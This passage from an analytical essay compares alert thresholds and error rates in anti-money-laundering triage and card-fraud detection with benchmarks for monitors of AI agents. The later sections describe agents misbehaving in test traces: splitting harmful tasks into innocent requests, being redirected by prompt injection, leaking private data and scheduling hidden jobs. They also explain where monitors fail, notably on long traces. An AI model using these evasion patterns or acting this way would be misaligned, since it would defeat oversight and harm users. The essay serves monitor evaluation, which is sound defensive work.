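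The random walks are less useful than this suggests, because they require the bank to know the outcome of every case immediately, and investigations take weeks. When the team replaced the most recent outcomes with a model's guesses to simulate a seven-day delay, the walks improved recall by at most 6.4 points, and added nothing once the model had the simple counts of counterparties. About 91% is a more realistic result than 95%.

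The best networks kept 30 days of suspicious transfers but only one day of legitimate ones, and keeping legitimate transfers for longer made the model worse. This is a little like the dilution Lim and colleagues found when they averaged over long histories with TRACK's competitors. But one day is too short in practice for a bank that needs a week to learn which transfers were legitimate, so the researchers suggest seven days in that case.

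If 3% of 100,000 alerted accounts are suspicious, 90% recall at a 20% false-positive rate would leave reviewers with 2,700 suspicious accounts and 19,400 benign ones.

| | Before triage | After triage | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Benign accounts | 97,000 | 19,400 | 77,600 |
| All alerts | 100,000 | 22,100 | 77,900 |
| Precision | 3% | 12% | |

The workload falls by 78%, but the bank misses 300 cases that it would otherwise have reported, and 88% of the remaining alerts are still false. The likelihood ratio of surviving triage is 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), which is low for a model with so many features. One reason may be that the rules have already removed the easy cases, so everyone left looks somewhat like a launderer.

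The 20% false-positive rate is a daily rate that applies only to accounts that have already triggered a rule. If the rules flag 1% of benign accounts on a given day, rules and triage together flag 0.2%, so quoting 20% as the rate for the whole system would overstate it by a factor of 100. Quoting the "80% reduction in false positives" without mentioning the lost cases would make the model look better than it is.

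Naser Eddin and colleagues cite other studies on real data, including one with over 80% recall at the same 20% false-positive rate and others with 64% recall at 6% and 52% at 5%. They caution that these results are hard to compare because the data and metrics differ. If a bank could achieve 52% recall at a 5% false-positive rate on the pool in the table, precision would reach about 24%, but the bank would miss nearly half of the suspicious accounts.

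Banks rarely publish transaction data, so many newer tests use simulated customers. Nahimana and Gaba trained models on 9.5 million synthetic transactions, of which about 0.1% were laundering, and chose a threshold for roughly 90% precision. On 1.43 million later transactions, their best single model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. That precision, 89%, is far higher than any bank reports. But if laundering was as common in the test period as in the whole dataset, the model missed more than 95% of about 1,430 laundering transactions. Combining it with several anomaly detectors reduced the alerts to 65 and the correct ones to 59, so it did not improve recall.

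These transactions are synthetic, so the exact numbers may not hold for real banks. But they show that a bank could eliminate nearly all of its false alerts by accepting very low recall. Poor rules may partly explain a precision of 5%, but one would also expect it if banks fear a missed case more than a wasted review.

### The cases nobody reviewed

Naser Eddin and colleagues could measure recall only among accounts that the rules had flagged, because their dataset contains no other transfers. If the rules flag 40% of the customers who should be reported and triage keeps 90% of those, the bank finds 36% overall. A triage model can't find the 60% that the rules missed, because it only removes alerts.

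This selection also affects what a model learns. If the rules flag students for almost any cash deposit but restaurants only for unusually large ones, the training data will contain many harmless students and only the most unusual restaurants. The model may then greatly overestimate the risk from restaurants. It could still sort alerts from the same rules quite well, but it would probably do badly if the bank used it to score all customers or changed the rules without retraining it.

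Some researchers instead treat everyone without a label as benign. This puts undetected launderers into the benign training set and teaches the model to ignore customers like them. Badal-Valero and colleagues, in a study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, did this deliberately to find undetected colluders. Their data covered 335 suppliers of a company on trial for money laundering, 23 of whom investigators had identified as colluders. They labelled the other 312 as honest and looked for those that the models classified as colluders, on the theory that investigators had missed them. The method produces leads but doesn't show how many of them are wrong.

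Triage can make the selection worse over time. Once a bank closes low-scoring alerts without review, it no longer learns which of them were suspicious, and the next model trains on a narrower set of cases. If the bank counts the closed alerts as benign, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. Features based on previous reports carry a similar risk. A customer linked to somebody the bank has reported gets a higher score, so the bank reviews that customer more often and has more chances to report them.

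The usual remedy is to review a random sample of the closed alerts. In the triage example, a 2% sample of the 77,900 closed alerts would take about 1,560 reviews and find six of the 300 lost cases on average. Finding six would be compatible with a true loss of about 110 to 650 cases (95% confidence). This is a fairly large amount of work for an imprecise estimate, but without it the bank has no measurement of how many cases triage loses.

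### Do launderers know the thresholds?

This tuning assumes that criminals don't know the thresholds. Bank employees have helped launderers before, and an insider could reveal them. A launderer who knows a threshold can avoid the alert by making payments just below it, which is easier than making many tiny ones. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked.

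They reasoned that a leak should leave too many transactions just under the threshold and too few just above it. They sorted transactions into bins by the logarithm of their size and fitted a smooth curve to the bins far from the threshold. The curve gives an expected share n̂<sub>i</sub> for each bin near the threshold, to compare with the observed share n<sub>i</sub>:

ζ = Σ<sub>below</sub> (n<sub>i</sub> − n̂<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>above</sub> (n̂<sub>i</sub> − n<sub>i</sub>).

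A value of ζ clearly above zero suggests smurfing. Whether ζ was clearly above zero was judged by a lower limit, the 5th percentile of ζ across 10,000 new samples drawn from the data.

The team first tried the method on simulated transactions. When launderers split 0.5% of all transactions, every version of the test detected the splitting. At 0.1%, the test failed on a set of 50,000 transactions, but two of its three versions succeeded on a set of 250,000.

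They then applied the test to two confidential types of transaction from 2019, about 50,000 transactions of type A and 250,000 of type B. No version of the test detected smurfing. For type B, ζ was between −0.46% and 0.12%, and its lower limit was below zero each time. For type A, ζ was −0.97% or −3.22%, depending on how many bins above the threshold the test included.

The type A result is weaker evidence against smurfing than it looks. Smurfing can only raise ζ, and sampling error accounts for a few tenths of a percentage point, so a value of −3.22% probably means that the curve fitted the real data badly. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of type A transactions raised the same version of ζ by only about 1.5 points, so smurfing on that scale could have been present and the estimate would still have been well below zero. The type B estimates are much closer to zero, so the test would probably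 have revealed smurfing on that scale in type B transactions.

Jensen and colleagues could check type A in another way, because the bank abolished that threshold in 2020 or 2021. If launderers had been avoiding it, transaction sizes should have changed afterwards. The researchers compared the last month with the threshold to the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But at about 4,200 transactions a month, the 2019 volume, this test can only detect gaps of around three percentage points or more (calculated). Comparisons over more than two months did show differences, which the researchers attribute to the Covid-19 lockdown.

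Both tests could have missed a few well-informed criminals. The method failed to detect laundering in the simulation where launderers split 49 of 50,000 transactions. If one transaction in 10,000 is part of a laundering scheme, a dataset of that size contains only five such transactions. The method also assumes that launderers stay close to the threshold, so it would miss someone who deposits half the permitted amount. The null result makes a widespread leak of the type B threshold unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether a bank insider told a single gang.

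Learning one threshold may also be of limited help to a launderer. Spar Nord does not flag every transaction above the threshold, since that would produce too many alerts, and its other rules and models can flag transactions below it.

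## How card-fraud systems set thresholds

Card fraud is about as rare as money laundering, but its victims complain, so card issuers normally learn within weeks which frauds they missed. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) cite estimates that one card transaction in 1,200 is fraudulent and that between one wire transfer in 1,000 and one in 2,000 involves laundering. They calculate that if one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones would be right in only about nine of every 100 alerts.

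They also cite 0.04% as the share of active accounts that are fraudulent in a given month, about half the share of transactions that are fraudulent. If the two figures are comparable, a fraudulent account has about twice as many fraudulent payments in a month as an average account has payments of any kind (calculated). This fits how thieves typically use a stolen card, spending as much as possible before the bank stops it. The burst of spending looks unusual even though each payment may look ordinary.

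### Judging a payment by its history

Transaction aggregation summarises a card's recent payments in a few numbers, usually counts, sums and time gaps. If payment n has amount x<sub>n</sub> and occurs at time t<sub>n</sub>, a simple summary of the last w hours is

N = number of payments in the window, S = Σ x<sub>i</sub> over those payments, G = t<sub>n</sub> − t<sub>n−1</sub>.

An $80 payment in an electronics shop is unremarkable. But suppose it is the card's sixth payment in an hour (N = 6), brings the hour's total to $480 (S) and comes four minutes after the previous one (G). If the cardholder normally makes two payments a day, the pattern looks like a thief buying goods to resell. The classifier receives these numbers along with the payment's details, so it can give the same $80 payment a low score on one card and a high score on another.

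The idea is older than most of the research on it. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues), a patent that HNC Software filed in 1992, used such summaries. *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* (Hand, 2007) lists the patent's variables, which include the number of approved payments in the current day, the average spent per day over seven days and the highest monthly balance in a longer profile.

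Hand also describes an experiment by Chris Whitrow, of his group at Imperial College London, on 175 million transactions from 16.8 million accounts at one bank. In the data, which covered August to November 2005, 5,946 accounts, or about one in 2,800, had fraud at shop terminals. Whitrow compared seven kinds of classifier, using either single transactions or rolling records of one, three or seven days. In the group's published results on real data, aggregating transactions worked better than scoring them singly in many cases but not all, and the length of the window made a large difference. Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, performed best and seemed to benefit most from aggregation.

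The length of the window affects which fraud is easier to detect. If a cardholder spends $120 a day and a thief adds $300 in one afternoon, the one-day total rises by 250%, but the seven-day total rises by 36%. A thief who adds $50 every day for a week raises both totals by 42%. This increase is easier to detect over seven days, because the cardholder's own ups and downs partly cancel out. Systems can use several windows at once, as HNC's did.

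Aggregation also makes imprecise labels less of a problem. Banks can't always tell when a fraud began, so they may mislabel a single payment but still label the week correctly.

However, sums and counts ignore the order of payments. Five small purchases followed by a large one give the same total as the large one followed by five small ones, although only the first sequence looks like somebody testing a stolen card. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) covers models that keep the order, including hidden Markov models and LSTMs (neural networks that read payments one at a time and retain information about earlier ones). These models could also reduce manual work. According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), models based on decision trees rely heavily on hand-built cardholder profiles, which developers have to refine and then maintain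 efficiently in live use. LSTMs and random forests tend to catch different frauds, so combining them may be better than replacing one with the other. Either way, the output is a score, so the issuer still needs a threshold.

### What counts as a mistake

Hand criticises how an unnamed but well-known consumer credit organisation evaluated its fraud detection. The organisation calculated recall and the share of false alerts per account, and treated an account as flagged if at least one of its transactions was. Hand objects that almost any account will be flagged under this rule after enough transactions.

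The method also ignores speed. An account counts as caught whether the alert comes at the thief's second payment or the tenth. Hand's alternative follows each account's transactions until the system correctly flags a fraud or the record ends. It then counts transactions:

cost = alerts + (relative cost of a missed fraud) × missed fraudulent transactions.

Dividing the result by a scaling factor allows systems to be compared. If an alert costs 1 unit and a missed fraudulent payment costs 20, catching the thief at the second payment costs 21 units and at the tenth costs 181 (calculated).

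Hand also objects that the error rate and AUC don't account for the bank's costs. Hand, Whitrow and Adams (2008), in *Performance criteria for plastic card fraud detection tools*, propose two measures that match what a card company wants. One is the total cost to the company, and the other is the amount of fraud that remains when the company makes as many investigations as it can afford. Each measure leads to a different way of setting a threshold, and a third way is to limit the false-positive rate.

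### Three thresholds for the same scores

Suppose an issuer processes a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and is considering four thresholds. Its investigators can review 1,000 alerts a day. Each alert costs $5 and each missed fraud costs $100. These figures and the counts of frauds and false alerts are invented, and the rest is calculated.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | False alerts | False-positive rate per payment | Precision | Total cost |
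|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 600 | 0.06% | 40% | $65,000 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 2,400 | 0.24% | 20% | $55,000 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 9,990 | 1% | 7% | $78,700 |
| 0.3 | 850 | 29,970 | 3% | 2.8% | $169,100 |

An issuer that allows a false-positive rate of 1% would set the threshold at 0.5. This limits how often the system disturbs honest customers, but it still produces more than ten times as many alerts as the investigators can review. If errors were independent, a customer who makes 30 payments in a month would have a 26% chance of at least one false alert.

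An issuer that starts from its alert budget would choose 0.9. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, formalise this approach. The system ranks the day's transactions by their estimated probability of fraud and reports the k riskiest, where k is the number that investigators can check. The measure of success is the precision among the top k:

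p<sub>k</sub> = (frauds among the k riskiest transactions) / k.

Here k is 1,000 and p<sub>k</sub> is 40%. With k fixed, higher precision also means more frauds caught, so precision and recall no longer conflict. But p<sub>k</sub> depends on how much fraud there is. On a day with only 200 frauds, even a perfect system could not exceed 20%.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues concede that a live system can't rank a whole day's transactions, because investigators need alerts immediately. A practical substitute is to set the threshold using recent days' payments, in this example at the score that the top 0.1% exceeded. Counting cards instead of payments would also make sense, since one call to the cardholder can settle every alert on a card. If the 400 frauds scoring above 0.9 came from 40 cards, 40 calls would be enough to confirm them.

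An issuer that minimises cost would choose a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 2,000 alerts, which cost $10,000, and prevents $20,000 of fraud. Lowering it further to 0.5 would cost another $38,700 and prevent only another $15,000 of fraud. The issuer should therefore hire more investigators, but it could not learn this from p<sub>k</sub> alone.

The approaches also react differently when fraud increases. Suppose fraud triples, with the same spread of scores and no change in honest spending. A fixed false-positive rate would keep the threshold at 0.5. The cheapest threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.5, because more of the weaker alerts are now real. A fixed budget is convenient on normal days but works badly in this case. A threshold of 0.9 would now produce 1,800 alerts, so the issuer has to set it even higher and catches a smaller share of the frauds than before. All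 these figures are calculated.

The example assumes that every missed fraud costs the same. A real issuer knows the amount of each payment, so it can apply the earlier expected-cost rule to each one. If a review costs $5, a $20 payment is worth checking only if the probability of fraud is above 25%, but a $2,000 payment is worth checking if it is above 0.25%. This calculation still understates the value of an early alert, because stopping the card also prevents the thief's later payments.

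Minimising cost this way requires scores that are real probabilities, which many fraud models do not produce. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained some of their decision trees on balanced samples, in which frauds are as common as genuine transactions. This helps a model learn from rare cases but inflates its scores. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a score of 50% from a perfectly fitted balanced model means a true probability of 0.1%, and a score of 90% means about 0.9% (calculated). Balancing does not change the ranking, so an alert budget still works, but an issuer that used the raw scores to compare costs would review far too many payments.

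### Labels that arrive late

Issuers find out whether a transaction was fraudulent sooner if it triggered an alert. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators call the cardholders behind the k alerts and record which ones were fraud. For the remaining transactions, the issuer waits a number of days, seven in one illustration, and then assumes they are genuine unless a customer has reported them.

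The quick labels are therefore recent but few, and the model itself selected them. In the example above, a week of calls yields 7,000 labelled payments, while a single day of delayed labels yields nearly a million. The calls would barely affect a model trained on both together, but a model trained only on the calls would learn much about suspicious payments and little about ordinary ones.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on each kind of label and average their estimates:

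P(fraud) = ½ P<sub>calls</sub>(fraud) + ½ P<sub>delayed</sub>(fraud).

They report that, on two sets of real transactions, this approach produced substantially more precise alerts than a system trained on the pooled labels. They believe the gain comes from adapting faster to changes in spending and fraud (concept drift), and tests with artificial changes on chosen days supported this. Part of the gain might also come from giving more weight to difficult cases near the threshold. In a later paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, the team used more than 75 million transactions from three years to demonstrate the effects of drift and of fraud being rare.

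Drift can come from criminals reacting to a defence. After Britain introduced chip and PIN in February 2006, card fraud there declined. But Hand reports that Lloyds TSB, a British bank, saw more fraud with British cards elsewhere in Europe, where criminals could still use counterfeit magnetic strips. Fraud without the physical card also increased. A model trained on the previous year's frauds would have been fitted to patterns that had since changed.

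Honest customers also change their spending, often at the same time. Just before Christmas, for example, many spend in ways that look abnormal compared with their own past. Peer group analysis, which Dave Weston developed further in Hand's group, compares each account with others that used to behave similarly. If the whole peer group starts buying presents, an account that does the same no longer looks suspicious. Weston built peer groups for 4,159 busy accounts from three months of data, using the total amount, the number of transactions and the variety of merchants. The test month was the fourth, when 241 of the accounts had fraud. That is almost 6%, so precision measured on this sample would not carry over to ordinary use, where fraud is rarer.

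### Asking the cardholder

Even late fraud labels let an issuer estimate recall across all its cards without paying anyone to review a sample below the threshold. Cardholders often notice fraud on their next statement, whereas a bank that closes a laundering alert without review may never find out that it was wrong. Cardholders also have a financial reason to report fraud, because banks and merchants have to reimburse them, as *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* notes. The recall estimate is still imperfect because, as Hand warns, some people do not check their statements carefully, and others make a purchase and then claim their card was stolen.

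Bolton and Hand write that it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and that investigators who trace the transfers afterwards will not find all of them. The loss is also harder to estimate. An undetected card fraud costs roughly the amount stolen, but nobody can say what society loses when one drug dealer moves $10,000, so a bank has no obvious figure to use in a cost calculation.

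Cardholders know whether a payment was genuine, so they can also settle an alert at once by answering a text message, which costs almost nothing to send. If messages cut the average cost of an alert in the example from $5 to $1, including the nuisance to customers, the threshold with the lowest total cost would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The issuer would catch 750 frauds a day instead of 600, and its total cost would be about $35,700. But if one customer in ten failed to reply, the 10,740 alerts would leave 1,074 for investigators, slightly more than they can handle. Customers' patience is also limited, and Hand remarks that they are pleased that the bank cares, but only "up to a point".

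Asking a suspected launderer to confirm a payment would achieve little, since guilty and innocent customers would both say it was genuine. Some card fraud has the same problem. People who obtain cards with false details, or who run up debts before a planned bankruptcy, will confirm every purchase. Bolton and Hand note that the use of false details may not arouse suspicion until repayments are overdue, and that fraud statistics often leave out planned bankruptcies because banks record the losses as ordinary bad debt. Confirmation also fails when a swindler has persuaded an honest customer to make the payment, because the customer believes it is genuine.

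## Measured error rates on single agent traces

Researchers who test agent monitors rarely have labels like the fraud reports that card issuers get from customers, so they mostly use traces written by a language model, where they know in advance which ones are harmful. This makes error rates easy to calculate, but the rates depend heavily on what the researchers chose as a benign trace.

### Sequential monitors

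*Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of monitoring tasks that are split into several requests. A sequential monitor is a language model that estimates the probability that the user's requests so far serve a harmful goal. It updates the estimate after each request and stops the session if the estimate crosses a threshold. The dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes 582 harmful agent tasks, each split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 benign tasks of the same form.

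Pramod and colleagues, who reused the data and prompts, report that Chen's team compared ten models as monitors. A small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in its prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Chen's team counted an attack as caught if the monitor flagged it by the request that made the goal achievable, and a flag on the first request earned full credit. They reported F1 and the share of attacks stopped. These measures put little weight on false alerts. Half of this set is harmful, so a monitor that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67 (calculated here).

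Pramod and colleagues were stricter and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of benign traces. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, none of the four prompts with worked examples could meet this limit, because between 10% and 31% of benign traces received the maximum score and were flagged even at the highest threshold. With Qwen3.6, another open model, two of the four failed. The rerun averaged five answers per score, unlike the original, but the failures are more likely due to prompts chosen for catching attacks producing suspicion scores that are too high for benign users.

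Chen's team also found that mixing unrelated benign requests into a harmful task made the task harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues inserted a benign request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average harmful trace from 30 to 42 messages. Recall fell for every monitor, but only by one to five percentage points. Their test diluted the traces far less than the case described earlier, where 99% of actions were harmless, and it used each trace's highest score, not its average.

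### High recall, poor timing

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has about 6,200 traces. Besides the split-up tasks, it covers prompt injection, where text in a tool's output, such as an email, contains new instructions meant to redirect the agent. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools' outputs. The team tested 17 monitor configurations, made up of 14 prompts and three set-ups of ready-made safety classifiers.

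The study measured whether and when a monitor flags a harmful trace. The harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the tool call that completes the overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68, so the window is messages 25 to 68. A first flag at message 14 counts as early, and one at message 71 counts as late.

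The table shows results for Gemma 4 on the split-up tasks. Recall and timing are the best values each monitor can reach while flagging at most 10% of benign traces. The best recall and the best timing may need different thresholds.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall per trace | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
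| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

On all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that read the whole conversation had a higher AUC than the monitor that read single messages, by 0.03 to 0.09. But the single-message monitor still caught 78% of harmful traces, so at least one step in many of these attacks looks suspicious by itself. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well monitors would detect harm that comes only from a combination of individually benign actions.

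Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or searching for somebody's credentials, and only one was plainly baseless. The monitor that judges overall intent also tends to flag the user's request just before the agent acts on it. Counting only flags on the agent's messages raises the share of this monitor's flags that fall inside the window from 17% to 41%. A company may want early flags on preparation if its alerts lead to a review, so the poor timing is less serious than it appears in the table.

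The labels are uncertain too. A language model marked the message where harm begins in each trace, and when a model from another company did the same for 40 traces, the two marked the same message in 27. The first model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful traces, and the recall and timing figures exclude those 105.

The team set the thresholds in the table using the same benign traces on which it measured false positives. When it instead fixed each threshold in advance, at the 90th percentile of 58 other benign traces, the false-positive rate on the remaining 525 ranged from 1.3% to 13% per trace. The monitor with the 1.3% rate caught only 54% of harmful traces. For the monitor that judges the agent's actions, the share of first flags inside the window fell from 43% to 21%. A percentile based on 58 traces is a rough estimate, and this rule lacks a safety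 margin like the one E-valuator adds.

Lowering the false-positive limit below 10% was difficult. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma 4, because too many benign traces shared the maximum score. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, had a similar problem. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign traces, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of harmful ones. This sample had about 130 benign traces (calculated from the published rates), so zero false alerts shows only that the rate is below about 2%. A monitor with a target false-positive rate of 0.009% would require much finer scores and more data.

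### When the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues also made 1,644 traces that each copy a harmful trace of a split-up task up to some point and then end with the agent refusing. They count any flag as a false positive if the agent refuses before its first harmful action.

Monitors that met the 10% limit on ordinary benign tasks did much worse by this standard. Those that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models, always because of the steps before the refusal. The monitor that judges overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of them on the nine models where it could meet the limit. It also gave the refusal an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on most models. The refusals mention a concern, such as fraud, and the monitor seems to treat this as confirmation that the conversation is about fraud.

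Whether these flags are false positives depends on the alert's purpose. If the alert is meant to stop an agent from doing harm, they are false positives, because the agent was about to stop anyway. If it is meant to find accounts that misuse agents, it is right to flag a user who sends a series of requests towards a harmful goal, even if the agent refuses the last one. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that suspicion is justified here for a monitor aimed at requests. A company has to decide how to label refused attempts before it measures error rates, because the same flags can count towards recall or towards false positives.

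Flags on preparation are more worrying for innocent users. A company's security team running phishing drills also drafts deceptive emails and looks up employees' addresses. The benchmark does not include such a team, but the rates of 28% to 48% suggest that a monitor could flag its work several times as often as ordinary work.

The prompt injection results show even more clearly how much the choice of benign traces matters. The benign traces here contain a malicious instruction that the agent ignores. The monitor of overall intent gave the maximum score to 63% of them and had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The monitor of the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985 and caught 99.7% of the harmful traces within the 10% limit. The two monitors had performed about equally well on split-up tasks, where the benign traces contained nothing malicious.

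### StepShield's two false-positive rates

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) reports a lower false-positive rate for traces of coding agents. In the harmful traces, the agent departs from its assigned task at a known step, for example by sending private data to an outside address. Language models wrote the traces from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. In one monitor, GPT-4.1-mini judges each step along with the five before it, and the first flag counts as an alert on the trace.

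In the main test, this monitor caught 95.4% of harmful traces and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. Of the harmful traces it caught, it flagged 89% at the harmful step or within the next three. A set of 847 text patterns caught 86% of harmful traces but also flagged 78% of clean ones, and its alerts on harmful traces came five steps too early on average.

Felicia and colleagues calculate that the GPT-4.1-mini monitor has a precision of about 60% when 8.1% of traces are harmful. That is the share in their full test corpus, which they set by choosing how many benign traces to generate. If one trace in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would work out to a precision of about 0.2%, or about one correct alert in every 600.

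The 5.6% comes from only six false alerts on 108 clean traces, so the true rate could be about 2.6% to 11.6% (95% confidence, calculated). In a larger test in the appendix, with 639 harmful and 639 clean traces, the same monitor flagged 36.4% of the clean traces and caught only 62% of the harmful ones. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller test more because its incident patterns were not used to develop the monitors. They say the clean traces in the larger test were artificially hard for the language model. That would not explain why the model also missed far more harmful traces, and patterns used in development would normally make a test easier. Without a better explanation, "between 5% and 36%" describes this monitor's false-positive rate more fairly than either figure alone.

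Short traces also keep the rate down. The traces have 3 to 20 steps, averaging about 13, and a single flag triggers an alert. If errors were independent, 5.6% per trace would correspond to about 0.45% per step. At that rate, the monitor would flag 36% of benign traces with 100 steps and 99% of those with 1,000 (calculated). These figures would be lower if errors clustered.

### Predicting harm from defensible steps

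The harmful traces in StepShield contain at least one step that is wrong by itself. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing individually harmless actions, because the monitor gets only the steps before any openly unethical one and must predict whether such a step will follow. In one example, an agent that handles university admissions publishes the criteria, changes the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses which applicants suit which professors. An honest admissions office might do all of this, but here the agent is preparing to pick candidates with ties to particular staff.

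The set contains 1,000 traces written by GPT-5-mini, each 5 to 10 steps long. Half are ethical and half unethical, in pairs that share a task. Human volunteers had an average F1 of 0.907 on a sample, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4. The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

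*PreAct-Bench* also reports precision, assuming that 8% of traces are unethical. The researchers based this figure on estimates of how many user queries to language models are malicious, and they call it only a proxy for how often agents misbehave. GPT-5.4 raised no false alerts but missed 31% of unethical traces. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. No model tested met the researchers' standard for an acceptable monitor, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical traces and have a precision of at least 70%.

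GPT-5.4 had perfect precision, but it was tested on at most 500 ethical traces, so its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% per trace. At that rate, if one trace in 10,000 were unethical, its precision works out to about 1%.

Letting models reason at length did not reliably help. Qwen3-30B missed 27% of unethical traces without reasoning and 52% with it. An analysis of the Qwen3 models' reasoning suggests that they often judged the steps one at a time or trusted anything that looked like a formal procedure. Pramod and colleagues also found little benefit from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. These prompts made Qwen3.6 produce 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered its AUC. They raised Gemma 4's AUC by at most 0.04.

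The next table shows how precision depends on the base rate for six of these results. Precision is calculated from recall and the false-positive rate per trace. In the two prediction rows, the false-positive rate is first calculated from the published precision.

| Test and monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Benign traces | Precision at 8% harmful | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
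| Coding agents, GPT-4.1-mini, small test | 95% | 5.6% | 108 | 60% | 0.17% |
| Coding agents, GPT-4.1-mini, large test | 62% | 36.4% | 639 | 13% | 0.02% |
| Coding agents, o4-mini, small test | 88% | 0.9% | 108 | 89% | 0.9% |
| Split-up tasks, Gemma 4, overall intent | 96% | 10% | 525 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Prediction, Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 14% | up to 500 | 35% | 0.06% |
| Prediction, Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 73% | 0.8% | up to 500 | 89% | 0.9% |

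At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even the two best rows would produce about 100 false alerts for each correct one, though they look excellent at a base rate of 8%. The 0.9% false-positive rate for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, comes from a single false alert among 108 traces.

### Longer traces and the ledger

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested how suspicion ratings change as traces get longer. In the base task, an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. In the malicious versions, the agent might pay the wrong person or split a prohibited payment into smaller ones. The researchers padded the traces with irrelevant email and file searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens. Seven Claude models then rated how suspicious each trace was, from 1 to 5.

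The paper's main measure is the suspicion gap, the average score of malicious traces minus the average score of matching benign ones. According to the abstract, standard monitors gave benign traces higher scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The discussion of results makes the more cautious claim that the gap shrinks to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If malicious and benign traces had the same distribution of scores, an alert would not be evidence of harm.

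The result is a good reason to measure false positives separately for long traces, but a gap between averages is not a false-positive rate. The test also used a single payment task with added searches, which may not resemble a real long session, where later work builds on earlier work.

Yang and colleagues propose splitting the monitor's work between two models. The first reads the full trace and writes a ledger, a neutral list of the facts that matter for a particular rule, such as who was paid and how much. The second assigns the score using only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens.

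The ledger also helped with monitors that refused to score traces. Under the standard prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to score between 80% and 100% of the traces about split payments, apparently because it treated the evaluation as a request to help with money laundering. A company would have to count each refusal as an alert or a pass, which would distort the false-positive rate or recall. Asking for a neutral list of facts avoided the refusals, but sometimes the list was so neutral that the second model missed the pattern. The method also needs separate instructions for each type of violation, so the developer has to know what to look for. The weakest model tested gained little on the harder types.

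Other results fit the idea of separating facts from judgement. The monitor with the best timing in the tests by Pramod and colleagues also extracts quotes first, then judges only those quotes. A monitor needs enough of the trace to connect the steps, but more text does not always help. In StepShield's larger test, recall fell slightly, from 62% to 60%, when the monitor was given all earlier steps instead of the last five.

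### What the benign traces leave out

The most obvious gap in these tests is the lack of long benign traces. The prediction test stops at 10 steps and the coding test at 20, while the benign split-up tasks average 28 messages. The padded payment traces are longer, but there are only 20 for each combination of length and position of the violation. An agent that works on a software project all day could produce thousands of actions, and these tests provide almost no evidence about how often a monitor would flag it. The tests also do not group traces by user, so they cannot show whether the same people repeatedly receive false alerts.

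Legitimate security work is also scarce. PreAct-Bench is a partial exception because cybersecurity is one of its five subjects, but its traces are short descriptions of steps rather than records of commands. A penetration tester scans networks, tries stolen passwords and gains higher privileges, all with the client's permission. A useful benign set would include traces of such work where the permission is visible and traces where it isn't, since a client may have signed the contract long before the session began.

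System administration raises the same difficulty. StepShield's harmful categories include changing access permissions, scheduling hidden jobs and deleting databases, but administrators routinely change permissions, schedule jobs and delete databases for good reasons. StepShield sensibly draws its clean traces from the same tasks as its harmful ones. However, the researchers checked the clean traces for obvious violations, had a language model classify each one, and regenerated those that failed human review. This improves the labels but may also have removed some of the benign traces most likely to cause false alerts.

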